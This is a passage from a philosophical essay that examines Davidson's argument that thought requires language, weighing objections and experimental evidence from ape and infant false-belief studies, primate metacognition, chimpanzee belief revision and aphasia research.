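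Carruthers accordingly explains surprise by proposing a mechanism that reacts to conflicts between the contents of beliefs. In the coin example, it receives the contents that there is a coin in the pocket and that there is no coin in the pocket, but not the information that anyone believes either of them. The conflict makes the person more alert, widens his eyes and turns his attention to the pocket. On this account, being surprised is being aware of these changes. This fits the example at least as well as Davidson's account does, because someone who cannot find his coin usually thinks about the coin and the pocket, not about his former state of mind.

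Davidson's better argument for step 2 comes in "What Thought Requires" (2001), where he asks what makes something a mistake. An octopus can learn to react in one way to the letter V and in another to W. Suppose it then reacts to a V the way it was trained to react to a W. Davidson says this counts as an error only by our way of grouping the letters, since whatever the octopus does fits *some* way of grouping them. He concludes that the creature itself has to be able to recognize error, and that a creature which cannot consider that it may be wrong has no concepts or thoughts. He would presumably say the same about Carruthers's mechanism. It can detect a conflict between two contents only if the creature's states already have contents, and Davidson thinks they have none unless the creature knows it can be wrong.

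Someone who accepts Bermúdez's success semantics will say that the octopus was wrong because it wanted food and did not get any. Davidson mentions that the octopus may lose a reward, but he does not think this makes its reaction a mistake. He has a point, since a gambler who sensibly bets on the favorite can lose money without making a mistake. But the octopus example shows only that something has to determine what counts as an error. Davidson takes this to be the creature's own grasp of error, and he gives no reason why its needs, its history or the way its states work together could not determine this instead. People also make many mistakes that they never recognize. Davidson can answer that they could recognize them, but he still has to explain why making a mistake requires being able to recognize one.

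### Two people and a lion

Davidson says in support of step 4 that communication in language is clearly enough to give a creature the contrast between belief and truth, but he admits that he does not know how to show that nothing else could. He offers an analogy with surveying instead of an argument. *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig 2011) points out that this analogy is how triangulation first enters his work. Someone bolted to the ground can tell a tree's direction but not its distance. Two observers who know how far apart they are can calculate the tree's distance from their two angles. If they stand 100 meters apart and each sees the tree at 45 degrees to the line between them, the tree is 50 meters from that line. Davidson suggests that two creatures need each other in a similar way to get the idea of an objective world, with language as the line between them.

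"What Thought Requires" replaces the surveyors with two people and a lion. Each person hides behind a tree whenever he sees a lion, and each can see the other hide. After a few repetitions, one will hide when he sees the other hide, even if he has not seen the lion himself. Then one day both see the same lion, but the light is poor or a tree is in the way, and one of them reacts as he normally reacts to a gazelle. His reaction differs from his companion's and turns out to be a mistake. Davidson says that the story describes only the sort of situation in which the idea of error could arise, and does not explain how either person comes to understand it. Triangulation is therefore necessary for thought but not sufficient.

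The second person also helps fix what a thought is about. Before someone believes that there is a lion, light leaves the animal, reaches the eye and stimulates the optic nerve. The philosopher Tyler Burge had proposed that the content of a perceptual belief is its usual or normal cause, so beliefs that lions usually cause are about lions. Davidson objects that patterns of light and nerve stimulation are equally usual causes of these beliefs. Burge replied that we can describe the relevant patterns only as the ones that lions produce. Davidson grants this but says that it only reflects the concepts we happen to have. We have a concept for lions but none for the nerve firings they cause, and using this fact to explain how anyone comes to have the concept of a lion assumes what needs explaining.

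Davidson thinks the choice of cause is no longer arbitrary once there is a second observer. The lion is the nearest cause of both people's reactions, since they do not share nerve firings or particles of light. Their beliefs are therefore about the lion, provided that each person also has a network of related concepts.

### Problems with the nearest common cause

Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, objects that the nearest common cause of two people's reactions is often not what they are thinking about. Suppose two people on a couch watch a news report from the Middle East. Their reactions share many causes, including the light in front of the screen, the screen, the signal in the cable box and the events abroad. The light is the nearest of these, but the two people may be thinking about the events. Davidson could say that he meant only the simplest cases, in which people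 look directly at a thing together, and that people's wider network of concepts lets them think about what is on the news. This defense is reasonable, but it means that the network determines much of the content of people's thoughts.

Even in simple cases, it is not obvious why two people are needed. Ludwig's paper discusses a book by Robert Myers and Claudine Verheggen, and Verheggen accepts that a single person can do something similar alone. That person can look at a table, turn away and look again, walk around it, and touch it while looking. Sight and touch reach the person by different routes, and the table is common to both. Davidson's two observers see the lion from different sides, so we already have to decide that these sides belong to one cause. Davidson complains that Burge reads our own classifications into nature, and the same complaint seems to apply here.

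Ludwig also objects that the triangulation argument is circular. It assumes that facts available to any observer determine what a thought is about. Davidson defends this assumption on the grounds that language is public and that we cannot separate working out what someone thinks from interpreting what she says. But these grounds are good only if thought requires language, which the argument is meant to establish.

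Burge developed his own view at length in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). According to the *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity*, he holds that representation first appears in perception, which human adults share with infants and many animals. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, explains that an animal can perceive an object as having certain properties without any linguistic ability, and without knowing what makes something an object of that kind, as long as it stands in a suitable causal relation to the object. Burge relies on the science of perception to say which relations are suitable. Davidson would repeat that scientists classify things with human concepts. But scientists also describe digestion with human concepts, and nobody infers that a stomach's function depends on agreement between animals. The real disagreement is over whether content is a natural fact that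 science can discover, like digestion, or depends on standards of correctness that only a thinker can apply to herself.

### Whether the partner has to speak

Nobody speaks in the story of the lion, so Roskies objects that nothing about triangulation seems to require language rather than some other kind of joint activity. She adds that triangulation could not give anyone the idea of an external world, because I have to see my companion as part of that world before his reactions can correct mine.

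According to Ludwig, Verheggen answers that triangulation without language does not fix what thoughts are about, but that conversation does, and supplies the idea of error at the same time. She imagines a woman, alone all her life, who goes to a bush where she has always found blackberries and finds none. The woman might "think" that the bush is now empty or that she took a wrong turn. Whichever she chooses will seem right to her, and nothing else can decide the matter. If two people disagree about whether it is the same bush, neither can settle the question alone, so they have to recognize a difference between what seems right and what is right.

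Ludwig replies that two people can disagree only if they already have thoughts and the idea of error. If we allow that they have these, we should allow that the solitary woman does too. She can then find evidence against her earlier beliefs, or recheck a calculation that has led her into trouble. If she acts on a wrong decision, the consequences will often show that it was wrong, so not everything she decides will go on seeming right to her.

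He then tests the argument with a castaway called Robin. Sand, sea water and coconuts on a desert island happen to form an exact physical duplicate of a living person. Robin has never met anybody, but she behaves just as that person would. She builds a shelter, looks disappointed at an empty blackberry bush, and lays out stones on the beach to spell HELP. On another island, a second Robin appears along with Friday, a duplicate of the original person's best friend, and the two meet and argue about blackberries. If the first Robin's behavior fits some very strange interpretation as well as it fits the natural one, nothing determines what she thinks. But then there should be a strange interpretation of Friday too, and the strange interpretations of the pair should fit together as well as the natural ones when they talk. So if Robin's thoughts are indeterminate when she is alone, adding a companion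 does not make them determinate.

Ludwig concludes that Davidson must at least give up the claim that a thinker has to *have communicated* with someone. Davidson could still hold that a thinker has to be able to communicate. Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, similarly argues that Davidson's reasons show at best that a thinker must be capable of triangulating. This weaker requirement allows Robin to count as a thinker, since she would talk fluently to the first sailor who found her, but it still excludes a dog, which would not be able to talk to him.

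Robert Lurz raises an objection that does bear on dogs. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, step 4 is that triangulation involves attributing beliefs to others, which requires language according to the arguments from opacity and holism. Lurz replies that those arguments show at most that we are not *justified* in attributing beliefs to speechless creatures. We clearly can do so, since people do it every day. A speechless animal might therefore attribute beliefs to another, justifiably or not, and triangulation needs nothing more. However, the people who attribute beliefs to dogs can all speak, so their practice shows only that a creature can have beliefs attributed to it without speaking, not that it can attribute them without speaking. Davidson still has to explain what speech contributes to the ability to attribute beliefs.

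Davidson explains this best with a story about a child learning the word "cow". She points at a bull and says "That's a cow." She may have made a mistake, or she may have a concept that covers both cows and bulls, and her reactions to that one sentence cannot show which. If she also learns to say "That's an udder" in front of cows but usually not in front of bulls, her teacher has more evidence. She masters the difference between truth and error when she learns to explain mistakes, with sentences like "I thought it was an oasis."

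Something like the udder test is possible without words. A hungry calf that goes up to a bull, noses under its belly and leaves has shown that it expected milk, which is evidence that it took the bull for a cow. The calf need not know that it made a mistake. Davidson held that we need relations among sentences to distinguish a mistaken belief from a different concept, but here relations among the calf's actions partly allow us to do so.

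Davidson could reply that the calf merely adjusts, and he would say the same of the vervet monkeys that Couto discusses. Young vervets sometimes give the wrong alarm call, and on one interpretation, adults then correct them. Davidson denies that correcting behavior teaches anyone that the behavior was incorrect, and he compares toilet training a dog or a child to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. The comparison is partly fair, because explaining a past mistake as a mistake is the one ability in his story that has no obvious counterpart in a calf or a monkey. But unless step 2 is true, someone could lack that ability and still have beliefs.

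### Roskies's dilemma

Roskies argues that no single reading of "the concept of belief" makes steps 2 and 4 both true.

On a demanding reading, a creature has the concept of belief only if it can attribute false beliefs to others. Most developmental psychologists have held that children cannot do this until they are about four. If these psychologists are right, step 2 is false, because younger children have beliefs without the concept. When a two- or three-year-old says "I think the ball is under the bed", we don't doubt that she believes it. Other psychologists think infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If so, infants have the concept without language, and step 4 is false.

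On a weak reading, a creature has the concept if it grasps that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies thinks Davidson meant this, because he treats surprise as sufficient for having the concept. But infants who cannot yet speak and some monkeys look longer at a scene that violates their expectations. She takes this as surprise, so on this reading step 4 is false again.

She also considers an intermediate reading, on which a creature must attribute beliefs to itself and others but need not understand false beliefs. She allows that language might be necessary for this. But she finds no good argument that every believer needs such a concept of belief, and points out that a creature would seem to need beliefs before it could have beliefs about them.

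Davidson has the most room to reply on the weak reading. Infants look longer when a scene does not match their expectation, but Carruthers's mechanism would produce this too, without any grasp of the difference between belief and reality, so looking times do not refute step 4. But if Carruthers is right about these infants, they have beliefs without the concept of belief, and step 2 is false instead. To save both steps, Davidson has to say that the infants are only startled and believe nothing. That is consistent with what he says elsewhere about infants, but then the argument can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept its conclusion. Couto notes that Davidson seems to drop surprise in his later papers and rely directly on the concept of belief, which avoids the objections to surprise but leaves step 2 with less support.

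The demanding reading poses a greater problem for Davidson. Three-year-olds speak and understand speech, so he cannot easily say that they have no beliefs. He would have to say that they acquire a weaker form of the concept of belief by learning to talk, and then explain why they could not acquire it any other way.

### Fellows's repairs

Roger Fellows agrees with Davidson's conclusion but not with his reasons. Fellows points out that radical interpretation supports only the claim that anyone who understands a language has the concept of belief, since an interpreter has to attribute beliefs to the people she interprets. Step 4 requires the converse, that anyone who has the concept of belief has a language.

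Fellows's new argument for step 4 starts from the difference between a change in one's beliefs and a change in the world. Someone who finds his pocket empty may conclude that the coin has fallen out or that it was never there. If it fell out, the world has changed and his earlier belief was true at the time, but if it was never there, only his mind has changed. Fellows argues that a creature that could not tell these cases apart would have no idea of an objective world, and that language makes it possible to tell them apart because that-clauses have fairly stable meanings. The man can keep the content "there is a coin in my pocket" in mind and compare it with the world and with what other people believe.

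This is a good account of what it takes to understand that one was wrong, but it explains less well why the stable item has to be a sentence of a public language. Fodor's inner code would also be stable, as would a remembered map that an animal could compare with the place in front of it. Fellows thinks the community matters because learning and training fix the meanings of words, but he does not rule out other ways of fixing content.

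For step 2 he argues that every concept involves thinking about what might have been. Suppose that everything red were round and everything round were red. *Red* and *round* would still be different concepts, so having the concept of a bone means knowing which possible things would count as bones, as well as which actual ones do. Fellows adopts Frank Ramsey's account of how to reason about possibilities:

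1. Add the supposition to what you already believe.
2. If the result is inconsistent, change as little as you can to make it consistent.
3. See whether the conclusion follows.

Beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together, so Fellows infers that anyone who reasons in this way has the concept of truth, and therefore the concept of belief.

The inference fails for the same reason as Davidson's account of surprise. We need the concept of truth to *define* consistency, but a creature could remove inconsistencies among its beliefs without being able to define consistency. The example of red and round also proves less than it seems to, because crossed trials can show whether a dog follows red or left, even if it has always met the two together. What the dog would do in a new arrangement is a fact about possible cases, but the dog doesn't have to think about possible cases for that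 fact to hold. In *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002), Beisecker is also unpersuaded by Fellows's additions, and doubts the whole strategy of giving the concept of belief such special significance.

### Couto's reading

If the argument for (c) is this weak, Davidson may never have meant it to establish (c). Couto extends her skeptical interpretation of Davidson to the argument from the concept of belief. On her reading, we are justified in practice in explaining Fido's behavior by his beliefs when doing so works, but unless Fido can speak, we can never tell whether he acts for a reason or merely reacts to a stimulus.

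Several passages support her. In "Rational Animals", Davidson puts the word "argument" in quotation marks when he introduces his two steps, and he admits that he cannot complete the second. In a 1987 paper he describes monkeys that cry out at danger, and says in parentheses that he is not arguing that they have no intentions or beliefs. She also quotes his remark in "Thought and Talk" that he has just outlined a proposal and not an argument, but he makes it a few pages before he turns to the concept of belief, so he is not describing this argument.

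Other passages are hard to read her way. In "Rational Animals" Davidson states his thesis as "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language", and he ends by saying that only communicators are rational. He also says there that we can keep explaining the behavior of speechless creatures by attributing beliefs to them, while recognizing that they have none. In "What Thought Requires" he says we have good reason to suppose that no other animal on earth inhabits the domain in which thought can occur. A skeptic would not say these things, so the more natural reading is that Davidson believed (c), argued for it, and openly admitted that his argument had a gap.

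Couto also raises a difficulty for her own reading. With people, as with animals, we often cannot tell which of several explanations fits what they do. Someone who pulls on both ends of a string may want to break it, or to find out which of her hands is stronger. If this indeterminacy makes us skeptical about dogs, it should make us skeptical about people too. Couto once hoped to answer that there is less indeterminacy where there is speech, but she now thinks that any indeterminacy would give the skeptic grounds for doubt. She now answers that Davidson did not think of beliefs as objects inside a creature's head, and so would not have discussed whether animals "literally" have them. She concedes that this may not save him from the objection.

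Davidson's interpretationism makes him unlikely to be a skeptic about animal minds. Such a skeptic thinks there is a fact about whether a dog has beliefs, but that we cannot find out what it is. On Davidson's view, a creature can have only beliefs that an interpreter could confirm.

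## Experiments on whether apes and infants understand error

Davidson admitted he could not show that only speakers understand that beliefs can be false. Psychologists have looked for this understanding in apes, monkeys and infants, and a single clear case would refute step 4 of his argument, the claim that this understanding requires language. The experiments bear less directly on step 2, the claim that every believer has the concept of belief. If a creature fails every test of understanding error, that is evidence against step 2 only for people who already think it has beliefs.

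### Where an ape expects a man to search

*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the best-known test for children, a short play with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, and Anne moves it to her own box. Children then say where Sally will think the marble is. The right answer is the basket, where she left it.

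A child has to understand a question to take the verbal version of this test. In nonverbal versions, the subject fetches or opens something, or watches while a camera records where it looks. Apes and monkeys did badly for years, and *Do Non-human Primates Really Represent Others' Ignorance* (2019) lists failures from 1999 to 2014.

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, got a different result when they tracked the eye movements of 41 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans watching films. In one film, a person in a King Kong suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. The man goes through a door to get a stick, and Kong runs away before he returns. The man then walks toward the haystacks, up the middle. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack as he approached, 20 looked first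 at the one where he had last seen Kong. In a second film, with a stone under one of two boxes, 17 apes looked first at the box where the man had last seen the stone, and 5 at the other.

A split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen by chance about one time in ten, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 5 about one time in sixty. When the researchers showed the haystack film to the same apes again, the split was 19 to 12, so most of the support comes from the second film.

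Kong or the stone had gone by then, so the apes were not looking for it where it really was. In half the trials it had also moved to the other hiding place after the man left, so an ape that looked at its last position would not have looked where the man had last seen it. In these trials the apes still favored the place where he had last seen it, by 10 to 6 in the first film and 9 to 3 in the second.

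Heyes suggested that the apes might be responding to the movements on the screen and not to the man's state of mind. The researchers therefore made a film in which plain shapes replaced the characters. Only 22 of 43 apes looked at either box, and 14 of those 22 looked first at the one that matched the false belief. That could easily be chance, but it is not far from the 17 of 22 in the earlier experiment, so this control is weaker evidence against Heyes's suggestion than it may seem.

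Another explanation is that apes know a rule about behavior, namely that people search for things where they last saw them. Heyes proposed a test for such rules in 1998. An animal finds out for itself whether it can see through unfamiliar goggles, and the experimenter then checks whether it expects somebody else wearing them to see. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, used a cloth barrier instead of goggles. About half of their 47 apes met a barrier that they could see through from close up, and the rest met an opaque one that looked the same from a distance. All of them then watched the same film. A man sees Kong hide an object in one box and then goes behind the barrier. While he is there, Kong moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes out and reaches toward the middle for six seconds.

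Apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque spent more of this time looking at the first box, while the others showed no preference. Both groups saw the same film, so the man's actions cannot explain the difference. The result is fragile, though, because only 30 of the apes looked at either box, and the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. Kano and colleagues also point out that apes could still predict the man's search by using the rule that people search in the last place where they had an unobstructed line of sight to the object. An ape could learn from the cloth whether it blocks a line of sight, then apply this rule without attributing beliefs to anyone.

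A defender of Davidson can therefore redescribe these results, but each new control requires a more complicated rule. A simpler rule may be enough to explain dogs' behavior, since *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that they do not draw on that experience to work out what others can see.

Apes have also passed a test that involves more than looking. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which a person struggled to open a box that no longer held his object. Apes responded differently depending on whether he had seen the object being moved to another box. They may have understood his mistake, or only that he had missed something.

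Another individual's ignorance is easier to track than their error. A 2025 paper by Luke Townrow and Krupenye reports that bonobos pointed to hidden food more often when a human partner did not know where it was. *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, a reply, argues that such an ability is not central to how apes interact with one another. The bonobos are also an awkward sample for testing Davidson's view, because there were only three and at least one, Kanzi, had spent decades learning to communicate with symbols.

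### The same question in infants

Many of the ape experiments copy experiments on infants. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person who had not seen a toy move reached for its new location. This suggested that the infants had expected her to reach for the old one. In 2011 Atsushi Senju and colleagues gave 18-month-olds either an opaque blindfold or a trick one they could see through. The infants then watched someone put on a blindfold before a toy disappeared. Only those who had worn the opaque blindfold looked in anticipation at the toy's old location.

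The line-of-sight rule fits these results too. Heyes proposed a simpler explanation of the blindfold study: infants who were familiar with the trick blindfold found it less distracting, so they were more likely to notice the toy leave.

Later attempts to repeat the anticipatory-looking studies had mixed success. Kano and colleagues report that the effect generally reappeared when the person whom participants were watching thought the toy was in the last place it had been. It generally failed to reappear in the harder version, where the person thought the toy was somewhere else, and in some studies participants looked mostly at the toy's last position. A participant who ignored the person's beliefs and just looked where the toy had last been would produce the same pattern. Apes therefore have somewhat better results than human infants on the harder version, although far fewer laboratories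 have tested apes.

Researchers from many laboratories formed a collaboration, ManyBabies 2, to find out how reliable the method is. They first tested whether participants distinguish knowledge from ignorance, which should be easier than recognizing false belief. Participants watched an animated game of hide-and-seek in which a chaser either knew or did not know where the other character was hiding. According to *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, the 703 adults distinguished the two cases, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not do so in the way the researchers predicted. The toddlers looked toward the real hiding place in both cases, and more so when the chaser was ignorant.

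Zimmer, who helped run the project, suggests that toddlers either cannot yet tell knowledge from ignorance or understood the films differently from adults. She finds the second explanation plausible because other research suggests that children in their second year are sensitive to what people know. The study did not test false beliefs, so it cannot show that toddlers fail to understand them. But since so many toddlers did not give the predicted response to ignorance, it is hard to trust evidence that infants understand error when it comes from the same kind of measure in much smaller groups.

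This weakens the case against step 4 but does little to support Davidson's argument as a whole, since he still has to account for toddlers who say what they think. He could answer that they get a first grasp of belief from words like "think", and Zimmer and colleagues have some evidence that fits this answer. In another of their experiments, 27-month-olds already tended to look more at the box chosen by a character who "knows" where a toy is than at the box chosen by one who "thinks" he does. But their preference reversed once they heard a question about the toy, and the experiment did not show that the words had taught them the difference.

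### Tracking beliefs without descriptions

In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013), philosopher Stephen Butterfill and psychologist Ian Apperly describe a system with which a creature could pass many false-belief tests without attributing beliefs. The system needs only simple relations between people, things and places.

1. The creature identifies what someone's movements are aimed at, such as getting a stone.
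2. It keeps track of what the person *encounters*, meaning which things have come into her field of view.
3. It treats her as *registering* a thing at the last place where she encountered it, even if the thing has since moved.
4. It expects her to act as if the thing were at the place where she registers it.

An ape with this system would look at the right haystack. The man registers Kong there, so the ape expects him to hit that one. The ape does not need to know that the man takes anything to be true.

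Registration is transparent, in the sense used for belief reports. If Oedipus registers Jocasta in the throne room, he also registers his mother there, because nothing in the system represents how he thinks of her. An observer with a minimal theory of mind could predict that Oedipus will look for Jocasta in the throne room after she has left without his noticing, but could not understand why he willingly marries her after leaving home to avoid marrying his mother. Butterfill and Apperly therefore predict that creatures which rely on the minimal system will be able to track mistakes about where a thing is but not about which thing it is.

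Jason Low and Joseph Watts tested this in 2013 with a toy figure that was blue on one side and red on the other. A man who wanted a blue figure watched from behind a display, opposite the participants, who were three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults. He saw a blue figure go from the left box to the right one. There it turned around, showing both colors to the participants but not to him, and went back to the left box with its red side toward him. He should now think that there are two figures, and look for the blue one on the right. Participants in all three age groups did not anticipate this mistake with their eyes, although they did anticipate an ordinary mistake about location. Adults could still work out the right answer when asked.

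This matches the prediction well. But the task also requires more than tracking a change of place, since participants must imagine how the turning figure looks from the other side. They might have failed on the eye-movement measure because they had too little time to do this. Infants also seem to do better than the minimal theory allows. Rose Scott and Baillargeon reported in 2009 that 18-month-olds could follow a mistake about which of two toy penguins was which. One penguin came apart and the other did not, but they looked alike when whole. A woman who wanted the penguin that comes apart returned to find a whole penguin in view and a cover hiding the other. Infants seemed to expect her to try the cover, even though the penguin in view was the one she wanted. They may have understood that she mistook one penguin for the other. They could also have reasoned that she wanted a penguin in pieces,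 saw none, and would look in the place she could not see.

Kano and colleagues say that apes need a test of this kind before anyone can conclude that they represent beliefs. If apes passed one, the result would be much stronger evidence against step 4 than the haystack results, because line of sight alone would not predict the man's choice. If they failed, that would not show that an ape's own beliefs lack fine-grained content, because an ape might think of a figure as the blue one and still be unable to tell that a man thinks of it that way. Low and Watts's adults, who certainly had the concept of belief, also failed when judged by their eye movements.

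### Declining a test of memory

It may be easier to understand that one might be wrong oneself than that someone else might be. In 2001 Robert Hampton reported an experiment testing whether two rhesus monkeys understood that they themselves might be wrong. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen and, after a delay, could usually choose whether to take a test, in which it had to find the same picture among four. A right answer earned a peanut and a wrong one nothing, while declining the test earned an ordinary pellet, which the monkeys liked less than peanuts. On some trials the monkey had to take the test.

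Both monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, which suggests that they declined tests when they had forgotten the picture. They had to choose before the four pictures appeared, so they could not have been reacting to a hard set of pictures. They also declined more often when Hampton left out the first picture, so that there was nothing to remember.

Carruthers has argued that experiments like this do not show that animals think about their own minds. His explanation, applied to Hampton's monkeys, assumes only that their memories vary in strength and that they prefer peanuts to pellets. Suppose a pellet is worth half a peanut to a monkey. The monkey then benefits from taking the test only if it has a better than one in two chance of being right, and with no memory of the picture its chance is one in four. A monkey that is more willing to take the test when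 its memory is stronger will choose well without considering that it has a memory or that the memory might be wrong.

Other critics thought the monkeys might have learned to use outward signs, such as their own fidgeting. In 2015 Benjamin Basile, Hampton and colleagues let monkeys ask to see the answer again before a test, and examined several such explanations. They found support only for the idea that the monkeys were monitoring their memories.

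This is a good reply to the critics who appeal to outward signs, but it does not answer Carruthers, because a monkey can respond to how strong a memory is without classifying it as a memory. It also does little to weaken step 4. A monkey that declines a test shows that it can use its uncertainty, but Davidson required it to understand that what it takes to be true may be false.

### Grapes behind lenses

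Carla Krachun, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello tested a contrast closer to the one Davidson had in mind. In their 2009 experiment, chimpanzees chose between a big grape and a small one. A magnifying lens made the small grape look bigger, and a minimizing lens made the big grape look smaller. Some chimpanzees still took the big grape.

An animal could do this by learning to pick whichever grape looks smaller, or by tracking the big grape as it goes behind the lens. Krachun and colleagues ran control tests that counted against both explanations. In 2016 Krachun, Lurz and others extended the result to a mirror that changed the apparent number of pieces of food and to tinted filters that changed their apparent color, though again only some of the chimpanzees succeeded.

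The lens task comes close to testing for the concept of belief on Roskies's weak reading, but the chimpanzees that succeeded may never have taken the small grape to be big. They saw a grape that looked big and chose as though they knew it was small. Similarly, a stick half under water looks bent even to people who know it is straight. A defender of Davidson can say that the chimpanzees had learned how lenses change the look of food, and that this is knowledge about lenses and grapes rather than about beliefs. This reply would be difficult to defend only if a chimpanzee was first fooled by a lens and then treated its earlier choice as a mistake.

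### The rattle that turned out to be a stone

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. They gave the chimpanzees a clue about which box held food, let them choose a box, and then gave them a clue that pointed to a different one. Some clues were weak, like the rattle of a shaken box, and others were strong, like a direct view of the food. The chimpanzees tended to keep their first choice when the new clue was weaker than the old one, and to change it when the new clue was stronger.

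*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes experiments of this kind, with 15 chimpanzees in two of them. In both, the difference was far too large to be due to chance. But weighing one clue against another requires little understanding of error, since an animal drawn to each box in proportion to the clues for it would make the same choices.

A further experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, is more informative. A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and chose that box. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which could have made the rattle, or a leaf, which could not. In another version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched to the other box more often after the stone than after the leaf, and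 more often after the picture than after the clear screen. A dislike of boxes containing inedible things would not explain this, because the chimpanzees were not hoping for a leaf either.

Jan Engelmann, who worked on the 2025 study, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that this behavior is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Hanna Schleihauf similarly says in ScienceAlert that changing one's mind when a reason fails is evidence of knowing why one held the belief. If they are right, chimpanzees understand that they had a bad reason for thinking the food was in the first box, and step 4 is false.

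But Rescorla's maps, which explained Chrysippus's dog without logical symbols, can also explain the stone without reflection. Suppose a chimpanzee starts out equally confident that the apple is in box 1 and that it is in box 2, and that one box in ten has a stone in it, whether or not it also has the apple. An apple in box 1 is certain to rattle. If the apple is in box 2, box 1 rattles only if it has a stone in it. When box 1 rattles, the chimpanzee's confidence that the apple is there should therefore rise to

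1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 91 percent

Then the experimenter takes a stone out of box 1. The stone was equally likely to be there wherever the apple was, and would have rattled by itself, so confidence that the apple is in box 1 drops back to 50 percent. Even a slight reason to prefer box 2 can now decide the choice. If the experimenter takes out a leaf instead, confidence stays at 91 percent, because leaves don't rattle.

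All the quantities in this calculation are about apples, stones and rattles. A chimpanzee that did something equivalent would respond correctly to a failed reason without thinking about its reasons. It would have to keep track of two possibilities at once, but there is independent evidence that chimpanzees can. Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities*, also found that chimpanzees did this more when they were in a group.

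Engelmann's claim is therefore too strong, but the calculation helps Davidson only a little. Using it to defend step 4 means supposing that the chimpanzee has states that represent where the apple is, change with the evidence and guide its choice. Starzak and Newen would count such states as close to beliefs, and if they are beliefs, step 2 is false. To keep both steps, Davidson would have to say that the chimpanzee merely adjusts its behavior. He could point out that a simple computer program can do the same arithmetic without believing anything. This reply is consistent but less plausible for an animal that makes the same correction for rattles and pictures, and that presumably uses what it knows about food in many other ways.

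Krupenye, who did not take part in the study, accepts that the chimpanzees reflect. But he told Scientific American that he is agnostic about what they think when they do, because it is unclear how an animal without language could represent a proposition. He suggests that they may think mainly in pictures. This fits the modest claim (a), because we cannot tell whether the chimpanzee that abandons the first box thinks that the noise was a stone, that this box is no good, or that the apple is in the other one.

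The 2026 abstract also describes an experiment that resembles Davidson's story of two people and a lion. A chimpanzee chose a box, with or without evidence, and then saw a competitor choose the opposite box. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, even when it could not see what the evidence was. The 22 chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the competitor had strong evidence and they had none than when it was the other way around. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 23, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, then one creature can treat another's different reaction to the same thing as a reason to change its own, without language. But Davidson said that such a situation makes the idea of error possible and does not guarantee it, and a chimpanzee without that idea could behave this way by copying anyone who has looked into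 a box when it has not.

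## Thought in people without language

A dog differs from a person in many ways besides lacking language, so when a dog shows no sign of some kind of thought, the missing language may not be the reason. People with little or no language provide a better test because their brains are human. Adults with severe aphasia have lost much of their language, usually to a stroke. Some deaf adults have never shared a language with anyone, because they cannot hear speech and nobody around them signs.

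People who lose language after a stroke may lose other abilities too, and deaf people who grow up without a sign language usually also miss school and a great deal of conversation. A failed test in either group could therefore have several causes. A pass is easier to interpret, because it shows that the person did not need whatever language he or she lacks.

### Reasoning after a stroke

In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported that a man with severe aphasia could still pass false-belief tests. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning* describes a later patient, PH, who had lost much of his grammar, including the ability to handle the embedded clauses used to report beliefs, as in "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket". PH nevertheless scored almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief tests, and he did as well on a nonverbal test that required him to recognize one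 person's mistake about what another believes.

Arithmetic can survive in the same way. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men in their fifties with large injuries to the left side of the brain. When matching sentences like "The man killed the lion" to one of two pictures, the men got between 32 and 49 out of 100 right, where guessing would have given about 50. Yet they knew that order matters in subtraction. On 40 problems that included both 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, they got between 35 and 40 right. On problems like 36 ÷ (3 × 2), where ignoring the brackets gives 24 instead of 6, they got between 43 and 52 out of 64 right, and no man made more than four errors by ignoring brackets.

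The men were probably not calculating in words. One of them matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits only 46 percent of the time, but he got 19 out of 20 multiplication problems right.

However, all three men understood many single words. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that such patients do well because they have mainly lost grammar and may still have some inner speech. On this view, people who cannot produce meaningful language or match simple words to pictures are the better test, and their reasoning is impaired. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* notes that earlier studies consistently linked global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension, with the worst numerical deficits.

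Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, explain why patients who lose language often lose other mental abilities too. The brain's language areas lie close to areas that support other kinds of thinking, so a large injury will often damage both. A single patient who has lost one ability and kept the other is therefore better evidence than any number who have lost both. This does not remove the doubt about inner speech, however. The patients are strong evidence that reasoning can continue without grammar, but weaker evidence that it can continue without words.

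### What the language areas do

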